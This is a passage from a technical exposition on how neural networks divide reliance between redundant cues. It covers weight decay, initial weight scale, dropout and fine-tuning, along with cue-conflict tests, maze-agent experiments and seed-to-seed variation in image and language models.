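This sort of weight decay can erase a cue that the network has already learned. Let *g* be the learning signal that all the weights share and λ the strength of the decay. If *u* = *v*, the weights for a cue of strength *a* grow at a relative rate of *a*·*g* − λ. Colour's weights stop growing when 3·*g* = λ, or *g* = λ/3. Shape's weights then change at a relative rate of λ/3 − λ = −2λ/3, so they shrink exponentially towards zero. In a single layer shape would survive, because the decay on a weight shrinks with the weight while the signal stays the same.

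All this assumes that each cue has its own hidden unit. A unit that reads both inputs can combine them in the proportion 3 to 1 and use a single outgoing weight. The two-layer linear network with the smallest weight penalty does this, and the cues' contributions are again 9 to 1. Weight decay is therefore most likely to eliminate the second cue when extracting it takes extra units, as with a slab cue next to a linear one.

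### The size of the initial weights

Without any penalty, the initial weights can make the difference between the same two outcomes. To see how, write each weight as

*w_i* = *u_i*² − *v_i*²

and start both *u_i* and *v_i* at the same value *u0*. This describes a two-layer network in which each cue has two hidden units, one that adds to the score and one that subtracts from it. The overall weights start at zero whatever the value of *u0*.

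Let *a_i* be the strength of cue *i* (3 or 1), and let *g* again be the learning signal, which is σ(−*m*) for cross-entropy. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

d*u_i*/d*t* = 2·*a_i*·*g*·*u_i*  and  d*v_i*/d*t* = −2·*a_i*·*g*·*v_i*.

Each quantity changes in proportion to its own size, so the solutions are exponentials. If *G* is the signal accumulated since the start of training, then *u_i* = *u0*·e^(2·*a_i*·*G*) and *v_i* = *u0*·e^(−2·*a_i*·*G*). Squaring and subtracting gives

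*w_i* = *u0*²·(e^(4·*a_i*·*G*) − e^(−4·*a_i*·*G*)) = 2·*u0*²·sinh(4·*a_i*·*G*).

If *u0*² = 10⁻⁶, *u1*² has to grow a millionfold for *w1* to reach 1, so e^(12·*G*) is about 1,000,000. Over the same period, *u2*² grows by a factor of e^(4·*G*), the cube root of a million, which is 100. Shape's weight and contribution are then both about 0.0001. Colour contributes 3, about 30,000 times as much.

With a large *u0*, the weights need to change only slightly. For small *x*, sinh *x* is close to *x*, so *w_i* is about 8·*u0*²·*a_i*·*G*. The ratio of the weights is then 3 to 1, and the ratio of the contributions is 9 to 1.

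| Initial value *u0* | Colour's contribution relative to shape's when *w1* = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30,000 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1,400 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 68 to 1 |
| 1 | 9.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 9.0 to 1 |

A small initial scale also magnifies slight advantages. If colour had a strength of 1.1 and shape a strength of 1, colour would contribute about 1.2 times as much as shape with a large initial scale, but nearly 4 times as much with *u0* = 0.001.

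If the strengths are exactly equal, the initial weights determine how reliance is split between the cues. The two sinh terms are then identical, so the ratio of the contributions stays equal to the ratio of the squared initial weights throughout training. If a seed starts colour's weights three times as large as shape's, the network relies on colour nine times as much as on shape. This is one way the same training recipe can produce networks that rely on different cues.

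Woodworth and colleagues derived the sinh formula for linear regression with squared error. They call the small-start case the *rich regime* and the large-start case the *kernel regime*, because with a large start the neural tangent kernel hardly changes during training. They also proved that when training fits the data perfectly, the result minimises a penalty on the overall weights, which approaches the sum of squares for a large start and the sum of absolute values for a small one. The two theories of neglected cues from earlier sections belong to opposite ends of this range. Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem on gradient starvation uses the linear approximation that holds in the kernel regime, while Morwani and colleagues proved exclusive use for networks in a rich regime.

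Woodworth and colleagues show that, for some problems, the two-layer model gets close to the smallest sum of absolute weights only if *u0* is exponentially small, whereas a moderately large *u0* is enough to approximate the smallest sum of squares. With three or more layers, the initial value doesn't need to be nearly as small. If *w_i* = *u_i*³ − *v_i*³ and *u0*³ = 10⁻⁶, the same calculation gives a ratio of about a million to one when *w1* reaches 1, compared with 30,000 to one for two layers.

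Increasing width has the opposite effect. In a model where each input has *k* hidden units with random weights, Woodworth and colleagues found that the regime depends on the size of the network's initial output multiplied by √*k*. Widening such a network while keeping its initial output the same therefore moves it towards the kernel regime, and so towards the less extreme split.

It is less clear where ordinary networks fall. Woodworth and colleagues multiplied the usual initial weights of several nonlinear networks by different factors and found that the usual scale is just outside the kernel regime. For a network with 5,000 hidden units that classified handwritten digits, test error was about 1.4% when they at most doubled the initial weights, and about 2.4% when they multiplied them by 50 or more. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly, so the initial scale changed what they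 learned. However, these experiments did not measure reliance on separate cues, so they don't justify reading a ratio for a real network off the table above.

As with weight decay, the extreme ratios occur only when each cue has its own hidden units. In a linear network whose hidden units all receive both inputs, every gradient step changes a unit's input weights in a 3 to 1 ratio, so the contributions end up at 9 to 1 however small the initial weights are.

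### Dropout on the inputs

Dropout can make the two cues count equally, which no penalty in the first table can do. Suppose dropout sets each input to zero with probability *p*, independently of the other, and divides the inputs it keeps by 1 − *p* so that each input's average stays the same. Let *c1* = 3·*w1* and *c2* = *w2* be the contributions of colour and shape, and let training minimise the squared difference between the score and the label.

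With both cues equal to the label, the average score (multiplied by the label) is *c1* + *c2*. Each contribution also varies randomly, because it is either 0 or *c_i*/(1 − *p*), and this adds a variance of *c_i*²·*p*/(1 − *p*). The expected loss is therefore

(1 − *c1* − *c2*)² + *p*/(1 − *p*)·(*c1*² + *c2*²).

Setting both derivatives to zero gives *c1* = *c2* = 1/(2 + *p*/(1 − *p*)). At *p* = 0.5 each cue contributes 1/3, and at *p* = 0.9 each contributes 1/11. The strengths 3 and 1 do not affect the result, because the extra term penalises the contributions, not the weights. In terms of the weights, the extra term is *p*/(1 − *p*)·(9·*w1*² + *w2*²), a form of weight decay with a coefficient nine times as large for colour's weight as for shape's.

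| Split at *p* = 0.5 | Best contributions | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.50 and 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.49 and 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Equal | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.33 |

Input dropout protects the network against losing either cue. It also makes the answer to "did it learn yellow or line?" less definite, because equal contributions from the two cues leave the yellow gem and the red line tied.

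The cue strengths still affect how long training takes. Gradient descent learns colour faster at first, and shape catches up later. With strengths of 100 and 1, the contributions would take thousands of times as long to become equal as gradient descent takes to learn colour, so a run of ordinary length might end well before they are equal.

Cross-entropy gives a similar result. When dropout removes colour from an example, the margin comes from shape alone, so shape's learning signal no longer depends on how well the network has learned colour. This interrupts gradient starvation. At *p* = 0.5, both contributions keep growing slowly while the gap between them settles at about 1.1, so their ratio approaches 1.

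In real data, a single input rarely carries only one cue. Yellowness and line shape occupy the same pixels, so dropping pixels weakens both. Even when two cues occupy separate pixels, dropout equalises contributions across pixels rather than across cues. If colour is spread over *n1* inputs and shape over *n2* others, the smallest dropout penalty for spreading a contribution *c_i* over its inputs is *c_i*²/*n_i*, so the best contributions are proportional to *n1* and *n2*. If the background fills nine times as many pixels as the animal, and each pixel carries its cue equally reliably, pixel dropout gives the background nine times the animal's influence.

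### Why dropout on hidden units often leaves one cue

Experiments with competing cues seem to contradict this result. In the two-moon experiment, dropout left the boundary almost straight. Shah and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout on their slab datasets still relied only on the simplest cue.

The likely reason is that dropout usually acts on hidden units, and many hidden units can carry the same cue. Suppose 100 hidden units each contribute *c* to the score, and dropout removes them independently. The expected loss is the same as before with 100 terms in place of two:

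(1 − 100·*c*)² + *p*/(1 − *p*)·100·*c*².

At *p* = 0.5 the lowest value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The formula doesn't depend on what each unit detects. A network with 100 units for colour has exactly the same loss as one with 50 for colour and 50 for shape, because every unit indicates the right label on every training example. Dropout favours spreading the score over many units, and the easiest way to do that is to duplicate the cue the network learns first. Even with only 20 colour units, the chance that 50% dropout removes all of them at once is about one in a million, so the network almost never has to rely on shape alone.

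In the slab datasets, even dropout on the inputs would not remove the simple cue while leaving the slabs intact, because the data are randomly rotated.

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, analysed the effect on hidden units exactly, for linear networks with one hidden layer and squared error. They showed that dropout adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

*p*/(1 − *p*) · the sum, over hidden units, of (size of incoming weights)²·(size of outgoing weights)².

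They then proved that the best solution is *equalized*, meaning that the product of incoming and outgoing weight sizes is the same for every hidden unit. Dropout therefore favours many units of limited influence over a few important ones.

An equalized network can still rely on a single cue. Mianjy and colleagues prove that every network of this type has an equalized counterpart that computes the same function, even if that function uses only colour. Their analysis assumes uncorrelated inputs, so it doesn't directly cover cues that always coincide. In the linear model of the yellow line, dropout changes how far each hidden unit's input weights move at a given step, but they always move in a ratio of 3 to 1. If the weights start near zero, the contributions end up at 9 to 1, with or without dropout.

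Nonlinear networks behave similarly. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, derived the corresponding penalty for networks with squared error and dropout after the last hidden layer. It is proportional to the sum of the squared outputs of the individual units. If the outputs of two units must add up to a certain pattern across the training examples, the sum of squares is smallest when each unit produces half of it, so the penalty pushes both units to respond to the same thing.

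Zhang and Xu observed this in trained networks. In one experiment, a network learned a function of ten inputs that a single hidden unit could compute. With dropout, the incoming weights of its hidden units lined up in two directions, whereas without dropout they stayed scattered. An image network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, also had fewer distinct weight directions with dropout. Ordinary training with very small batches, which is noisy in a different way, didn't have this effect. These results support the idea that dropout produces copies, but they don't show whether the copies crowd out a second cue, because none of the tasks had two known cues in competition.

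*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) provides some evidence that they can. Small networks learned three tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four input bits is odd or even. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, re-expressed their hidden activations as combinations of features. The study then calculated an effective number of features from each feature's share of the total activity. For ten features, this number is ten if they are equally active and little more than one if a single feature accounts for nearly all the activity.

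Dropout reduced the effective number by up to 50%, with the largest reductions in narrow networks. The proposed explanation is that storing each feature in several units uses up space, so the network drops the less essential features. The finding is reported as exploratory, and accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some of the missing features may be ones the networks needed but failed to learn.

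### What a single training run keeps

Dropout can spread reliance over several cues only if the network already encodes them. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, explain why a single training run may not encode several cues. They define a *feature* as a number computed from the input, such as the output of a hidden unit, and a *representation* as a set of features. They measure a representation by the lowest loss that a linear classifier can reach with it. A feature adds nothing if including it does not lower this loss.

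They argue that such a feature may not persist, even if it would be very useful on its own or on different data. By this definition, shape adds nothing once colour classifies every example correctly. As a strict rule this would be too strong, since the single-layer model keeps a tenth of its margin on shape. It fits the two-layer model with separate units and weight decay much better, where shape's weights shrink to zero because colour already classifies the examples.

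Zhang and Bottou tested how weight decay affects this loss of features. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10, then froze it and trained only a new linear classifier on CIFAR-100. They also ran the experiment with the two datasets swapped.

| | CIFAR-10 | Transfer to CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | Transfer to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 91.4% | 49.7% | 70.4% | 78.9% |
| Slight weight decay | 94.9% | 29.2% | 76.8% | 75.9% |

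Weight decay improved both networks' accuracy on their original task but made their features less useful for the other task. This loss was far larger for the network that first learned ten classes, probably because telling 100 classes apart requires more features, which leaves fewer for weight decay to remove.

In a second set of experiments, Zhang and Bottou trained several copies of a standard network, ResNet50, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed. They then joined the copies' features and trained a linear classifier on them to identify species in iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

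| Source of the features | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% |
| One network with layers four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% |
| Four ResNet50s trained together as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% |
| Four ResNet50s trained separately, then joined | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% |
| Ten ResNet50s trained separately, then joined | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% |

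The two versions with four ResNet50s make the most informative comparison because they have the same design and size. When the four networks trained together, they shared one loss, so whatever one learned reduced the signal for the other three. When they trained separately, each had to solve the whole task by itself, and their combined features were more useful for iNaturalist. Fine-tuning the joined networks in one further run lost much of the benefit, which suggests that a shared loss removes redundant features as well as preventing new ones.

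Combining separately trained networks spreads reliance across cues only if the networks learn different cues. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of independently trained networks still relied only on the simplest cue in their slab datasets. When networks learn the same cue whatever the seed, researchers have to train them explicitly to differ.

These transfer results are only indirect evidence about whether networks use redundant cues. A linear classifier trained on the features for a new task measures what the original network encodes, not what it relies on. The joined networks could also do better on iNaturalist because they contain features unrelated to the ImageNet labels, rather than a second cue for those labels.

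### Very large dropout in fine-tuning

A pretrained network already encodes many cues, which gives dropout more cues to spread reliance across. Suppose the hidden units are frozen, and 90 of them detect colour at strength 3 while 10 detect shape at strength 1. With a small squared-weight penalty on the final layer, colour contributes 81 times as much as shape. With dropout and squared error, every unit contributes equally regardless of its signal strength, so the ratio falls to 9 to 1, and colour still contributes more only because more units detect it.

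Higher dropout rates also make it more likely that an entire cue disappears. If ten units carry colour, 50% dropout removes all of them on about one example in a thousand. At 90%, this happens on about one example in three, and the network must then use the remaining cues.

Fine-tuning with moderate dropout is an old technique. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) describes a pretrained digit classifier that made about 118 errors after ordinary fine-tuning and about 92 after fine-tuning with dropout, which removed half the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs at each step. In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (2024), Zhang and Bottou raised the rate to about 90% and applied dropout only to the last hidden layer. They used four image collections, each divided into four parts that show the same classes in different ways, such as sketches and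 photographs. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 on three parts and tested it on the fourth.

| Dropout rate | VLCS | Office-Home | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.3% | 71.4% | 87.3% | 51.0% |
| 50% | 79.7% | 73.1% | 88.0% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 80.1% | 73.6% | 88.5% | 53.9% |
| 95% | 80.4% | 73.0% | 88.4% | 52.3% |

On average, 90% dropout raised accuracy on the unfamiliar part from 72.0% to 74.0%. Averaging the predictions of several fine-tuned networks, a common alternative, reached at most 72.9%. For a much larger network, a vision transformer with 304 million parameters, dropout raised average accuracy from 70.5% to 71.4%. The gains are modest but fairly consistent. On VLCS, 50% dropout was enough to give the ResNet50 at least half of its gain.

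Zhang and Bottou's explanation relies on features that add something to some subsets of the other features but not to the full set. Dropout constantly creates such subsets, so training gives these features some weight. They also state that in a linear model, dropout and a squared-weight penalty are equivalent in encouraging the use of more features. In the yellow-line model, this is true only if the cues are equally strong. If they aren't, the squared penalty preserves the 9-to-1 split, while input dropout removes it.

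Better accuracy on unfamiliar images is consistent with these networks relying on more cues, but doesn't prove that they do. A network could also improve by switching from one cue to a single, more reliable one. Or dropout might only reduce overfitting to the few thousand fine-tuning images. Telling these explanations apart would require changing individual cues and measuring how much the fine-tuned network's output changes.

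Results from other starting points do support the claim that dropout depends on existing features. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet50 on VLCS from random weights, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% reduced accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images. They also compared two networks pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs, one with a simple procedure and one with much more varied image distortions. Very large dropout raised average accuracy by 0.6 points for the first network and 2.0 points for the second. Zhang and Bottou attribute the difference to the second network's richer features, which they infer from its training procedure and its better results after ordinary fine-tuning.

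## Testing behaviour by setting the cues against each other

We need tests that change the cues in the input to find out whether dropout made the fine-tuned networks use more cues or just a better one. These tests require only the altered inputs and the network's scores on them, so they work even when nobody can inspect the network's internals.

### Four ways to alter a cue

Start with ordinary inputs, on which the cues agree, and make altered copies of them:

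- *Randomize* one cue by giving each input the cue value of another input picked at random. The cue then carries no information about the label.
- *Swap* one cue by giving each input the value that goes with the other label. Every copy is then a conflict case.
- *Delete* one cue by giving it a value that favours neither label.
- *Delete both* cues at once.

The table shows the effect of these changes on three networks from the two-cue model, whose coefficients are the contributions of colour and shape. Each cell gives the margin for the original label, then the accuracy, with a tie counted as 50% accuracy.

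| Change | Colour only (1, 0) | Mostly colour (0.9, 0.1) | Even split (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1; 100% | 1; 100% | 1; 100% |
| Randomize colour | 1 or −1; 50% | 1 or −0.8; 50% | 1 or 0; 75% |
| Randomize shape | 1; 100% | 1 or 0.8; 100% | 1 or 0; 75% |
| Swap shape | 1; 100% | 0.8; 100% | 0; 50% |
| Delete colour | 0; 50% | 0.1; 100% | 0.5; 100% |
| Delete shape | 1; 100% | 0.9; 100% | 0.5; 100% |
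| Delete both | 0; 50% | 0; 50% | 0; 50% |

The first two networks differ in accuracy only when colour is deleted. The mostly-colour network still gets every example right, because a margin of 0.1 is enough for perfect accuracy in a model without noise. In a real network that difference would be easy to miss. If features such as background texture added random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the score, the mostly-colour network would get only 58% right after the deletion, compared with 50% for the colour-only network.

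The scores separate the two networks much more clearly, especially if you compare each input with its own altered copy. In this model the background adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels out. Deleting shape lowers the mostly-colour network's margin by exactly 0.1 on every input, and swapping shape lowers it by 0.2.

The even split is the overdetermined case. Deleting either cue leaves accuracy at 100%, so an experimenter who deleted one at a time and recorded only accuracy would conclude that neither cue matters. Deleting both reduces accuracy to chance, and swapping one cue produces a tie.

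Recording the margin is better than recording the probability computed from it. If each of two cues contributes 5 to the margin, the network gives the right label a probability of 99.995%. Deleting one cue halves the margin but lowers the probability only to 99.3%.

Deleting a cue can leave even the margin unchanged when the network uses that cue. Suppose a network adds *s1* and *s2* but limits the result to between −1 and 1. Deleting either cue doesn't change the score, but deleting both takes it to 0, as does a swap. Single deletions therefore can't establish that a cue is unused, however carefully one measures the output.

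Deleting both cues also tests whether the list of cues is complete. If accuracy stays above chance, the network must be using something else, as Scimeca and colleagues suspected of their face classifiers. The number of possible sets of deletions grows quickly with the number of cues, from 16 for four cues to 1,024 for ten.

Deleting a cue requires a neutral value, which may not exist. In the maze model, *s1* is −1 for everything that isn't yellow, so painting a yellow line grey swaps one colour value for the other instead of deleting the cue. Randomizing the cue avoids this because it uses only values that occur in the data. With two equally common labels, though, it changes the cue in only half of the inputs. The accuracy is then an average over agreeing and conflicting inputs, so 75% means the network follows the altered cue in half of the conflict cases.

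### Two published measures

Shah and colleagues, whose slab experiments provided the strongest evidence of networks relying on one cue alone, defined two measures for any set of cues *S*. Both replace an input's *S* values with those of a second input drawn independently. *Randomized accuracy* is how often the network still gives the first input's label. *Randomized AUC* is the area under the precision-recall curve on the same altered inputs, and it measures how well the network's scores rank positive examples above negative ones.

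Their standard for exclusive use is that randomizing *S* brings both accuracy and AUC to 0.5 and scatters the scores at random across the two classes, while randomizing all the other cues leaves accuracy, AUC and the distribution of scores essentially unchanged.

Accuracy alone is too weak a standard, as the mostly-colour network shows. When colour is random, this network's accuracy is 50%, the same as the colour-only network's. But shape still affects how it ranks inputs of the same colour, so its AUC is about 0.8 instead of 0.5. When shape is random, its accuracy and AUC are perfect, and only the spread of its scores between 0.8 and 1 shows that it uses shape.

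Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, use pairs of inputs instead. The conflict set for colour contains pairs that differ in colour but match in shape, such as a yellow line and a red line. The conflict set for shape contains pairs that differ in shape but match in colour. For each set *k* they compute

*S_k* = average of [same decision] − [same label]

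where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true of the pair and 0 otherwise. If colour is the suspected shortcut, then

shortcut bias = (*S*_shape − *S*_colour) / 2.

Suppose the designer wanted lines, so that the correct labels follow shape:

| Network | *S*_colour | *S*_shape | Shortcut bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly colour | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even split | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
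| Shape only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measure depends on what the designer wanted as well as on the network. If the designer had wanted yellow things, the correct labels would follow colour and the colour-only network would have a bias of 0. The measure uses only decisions, so it can't distinguish the first two networks. It also can't distinguish the even split from a network that follows colour in half of all situations and shape in the other half, because both get 0.5. When the cues always coincide in training, the training data contain no pairs of either kind, so someone has to build them.

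Li and colleagues tracked which cues networks relied on during training on coloured digits. The networks relied on colour first and on the digit's shape later. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, and training on smaller batches reduced it. The measured bias therefore depends on the training setup and on when in training it is measured.

### Does the answer depend on how the conflict cases are built?

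If the cues always agree in training, every conflict case is unlike anything the network has seen. Its choices in these cases may therefore be a reaction to strange inputs and poor evidence of the rule it learned. This problem is partly unavoidable, because two rules that agree on all the training data can differ only on other inputs. A more serious problem is that different ways of building conflict cases don't always give the same result.

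The original maze test had this problem. Langosco and colleagues' software shrank each picture from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels before giving it to the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined 100 mazes and found that the shrinking erased line objects about half the time, but gems only about 20%. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. An agent that goes to the gem when the line is invisible hasn't chosen colour over shape, so the test was weaker evidence than it seemed.

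Grammar experiments show the same thing with a different kind of cue. In a second task in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, networks put sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The verb should agree with "zebra", but a network could use the nearest noun instead. In some test sentences the misleading noun was in a prepositional phrase, like "peacocks" here, and in others it was in a relative clause, like "cabinet" in "the keys that unlock the cabinet". When only 5% of the training sentences had a clause in the middle, most networks did worse than chance on the first kind of test sentence and about as well as chance on the second. An experimenter who used only the first kind would conclude that the networks relied on the nearest noun, while one who used only the second would find no consistent rule.

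Some networks learned to form questions while also learning to copy sentences. When the copied sentences had fewer than five distinct structures, these networks applied the main-clause rule to structures they had seen in training but not to new ones.

It therefore makes sense to build the conflict cases in several ways. Results that agree across constructions probably don't depend on a quirk of any one of them. If the results disagree, the network's use of the cues may depend on context, and the most relevant cases are those that resemble the inputs it will receive in use. As controls, it also helps to make an equally large change to something irrelevant, which should have little effect, and to check that the network still performs competently, because the choices of a network that has broken down are weak evidence of which cue it relies on.

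### A thousand maze agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek designed their own maze experiments with these problems in mind. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. The mazes were 5×5 and had no dead ends, so an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. The objects had pure colours, and reaching either one ended the episode. These changes cut the training time for one agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so they could train 100 agents in almost every condition, varying only the seed. Each agent then ran through the same 1,000 new mazes.

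The measure of competence was average episode length. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object, while one that moves at random takes about 96.

They also measured how often an agent reaches an object by accident. In mazes with a yellow line and an *invisible* object, agents stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to the line. A complete preference for one object therefore appears as 80%, not 100%. If an agent seeks the gem in a share *q* of mazes and the line in the rest, it should reach the gem first in a share

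0.8·*q* + 0.2·(1 − *q*)

of them. An agent that gets the gem 65% of the time thus behaves like one that seeks it in three-quarters of the mazes. With 1,000 mazes the standard error is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so the test can measure a single agent's preference quite precisely.

Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference and remained competent. Many chose the line when it was green, and some lost their competence when it was blue. This loss suggested that the colour channels mattered, since yellow on a screen contains no blue. An agent that finds its goal through the red or green channel receives no signal in that channel from a blue line.

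To isolate the colour channels, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line, so that shape couldn't explain a preference. Many agents seem to have used both channels, and the rest divided roughly evenly between red and green. The agents that preferred red were somewhat less competent, perhaps because of the colours of the walls or of the agent's own figure.

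### Colour or shape was the wrong question

A simple additive model shows what these tests compare. Suppose an agent gives each object a score by adding *r* if the object appears in the red channel, *g* if it appears in the green channel and *l* if it is a line. In training, the yellow line always earns all three. The test objects earn:

- yellow gem: *r* + *g*
- red line: *r* + *l*
- green line: *g* + *l*

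The gem and the red line have the same red-channel value, so the agent's choice between them compares the green channel with shape. Similarly, the choice between the gem and the green line compares the red channel with shape. Neither test compares colour as a whole with shape.

| *r*, *g*, *l* | Gem or red line? | Gem or green line? | Red or green line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | gem (0.7 to 0.4) | line (0.9 to 0.7) | green (0.9 to 0.4) |
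| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | line (0.9 to 0.7) | gem (0.7 to 0.4) | red (0.9 to 0.4) |
| 0.25, 0.35, 0.4 | line (0.65 to 0.6) | line (0.75 to 0.6) | green (0.75 to 0.65) |

The first agent appears to prefer colour in one test and shape in the other, although the agent has not changed. The third chooses the line both times, even though the two colour channels supply 60% of its score for the yellow line. These agents can be described consistently by how much each relies on the red channel, the green channel and shape, but not by whether it learned colour or shape.

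If this is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also tend to prefer the gem to the red line, since both preferences grow with *g*. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this pattern across their 100 agents with an *R*² of 0.56, meaning a straight-line fit from one preference to the other accounts for 56% of the variation between agents. They call the relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they expected. In the additive model the fit would be nearly perfect if all agents relied equally on shape, so some of the remaining 44% may come from differences in how much they rely on it. Preferences also can't go much below 20% or above 80%, which makes the relationship less linear.

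One agent that fits the line badly supports this reading. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which is the order in the last row of the table. Ramanauskas and Şimşek likewise suggest that it learned to detect the shape and also favoured green, though less strongly.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a *red* line on a black background, where the goal appears in only one channel, and expected no split. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. They don't explain this result. Perhaps an agent that had never seen a green goal object could respond to green in any way, including by avoiding it. In other tests, some of these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek wonder whether the agents treated them as walls. If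 so, the extra green in the yellow line made some agents less likely to pursue it, and the test again measured something other than a preference between colour and shape.

### Rare outcomes

The largest group consisted of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave each agent 11 different pairs of objects to choose between and looked for unusual results. Some behaviours appeared only once or twice:

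- Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.
- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.
- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 had no preference between a white line and a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference at all and was competent in every test.

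Researchers who search 512 agents for oddities will find some that are flukes. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but each preference was within a few percentage points of 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek treat the cycle as a statistical accident. Agent-439's strong preference is harder to explain by chance.

A small study would almost certainly miss such an agent. If one run in 512 has some property, there is an 82% chance that none of 100 runs will have it, and a 99% chance that none of five will. More generally, if none of *n* runs shows a behaviour, its true frequency could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 runs.

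### Underspecification

These agents are a case of underspecification, and one of the examples that D'Amour and colleagues give of it needs no neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/*D*

where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. The early case counts determine only this difference, just as the training data for the yellow line determine only *c1* + *c2*. Two pairs of values that fit the early data identically can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of *D* they started from.

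D'Amour and colleagues point out that if the training data favoured the proxy, as with the ink marks around skin lesions, networks that differ only in their random seed should all show the same fault. Large differences between seeds suggest that the training data don't determine which cue the network uses. Agreement between seeds is harder to interpret, because the training procedure may favour one cue even when the data don't, as when the slab networks all relied on the simple cue.

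The procedure is to retrain a network several times, confirm that the copies do about equally well on ordinary test data, and compare them on tests that target a particular cue. The comparison shows whether the copies differ by more than chance would produce, and whether ordinary accuracy could have predicted the differences.

Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Networks that did well on one kind of damaged image did not reliably do well on the others.

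The language experiments come closer to a test of competing cues. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They swapped one word and recorded the change in the score:

similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking")

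A network that doesn't associate the profession with either gender should give a difference of about zero. Across the 100 networks, the correlation between these differences and the percentage of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, a similar measure ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, although every network was between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate on ordinary data. In both tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to how much a network used gender, so choosing the most accurate network would not have reliably selected one that made little use of it.

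In a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, D'Amour and colleagues gave the networks a dozen tests for shortcuts. Results on one test were little help in predicting results on another, except for some pairs meant to detect the same shortcut. They conclude that the result of such a test describes an individual trained network, not its architecture or learning algorithm.

### Language models with different seeds

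More recent work trains language models many times on the same data with different random seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family of language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training proceeded very similarly across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that models with different seeds assign to each next word. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, while smaller ones never did.

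These results are mildly reassuring about large models, but they mostly concern ordinary text, where the cues usually agree. Two networks could give nearly the same predictions on such text and still differ in the rare cases where the cues conflict.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, show that this can happen. They trained 80 transformers per setting to form questions, on data that fit both the main-clause rule and the first-auxiliary rule, and tested them on sentences where the rules conflict. A score of 100% means a network always follows the main-clause rule, and 0% means it always follows the first-auxiliary rule.

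With six layers, most networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. With three layers, the scores clustered around 70%, and few networks reached 100%. An average over seeds could hide this difference, because seven networks at 100% and three at 0% also average 70%. The six-layer networks still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the conflict sentences instead of accuracy, so the split isn't an artefact of counting answers as right or wrong.

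Larger models can also split in this way. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training 80 copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it hadn't learned to answer in the right format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or higher. The distribution of loss over all the training data had a single smooth peak across copies, so it didn't show the split. The experiment is only indirect evidence about competing cues, because it concerns a skill that models either acquire or don't.

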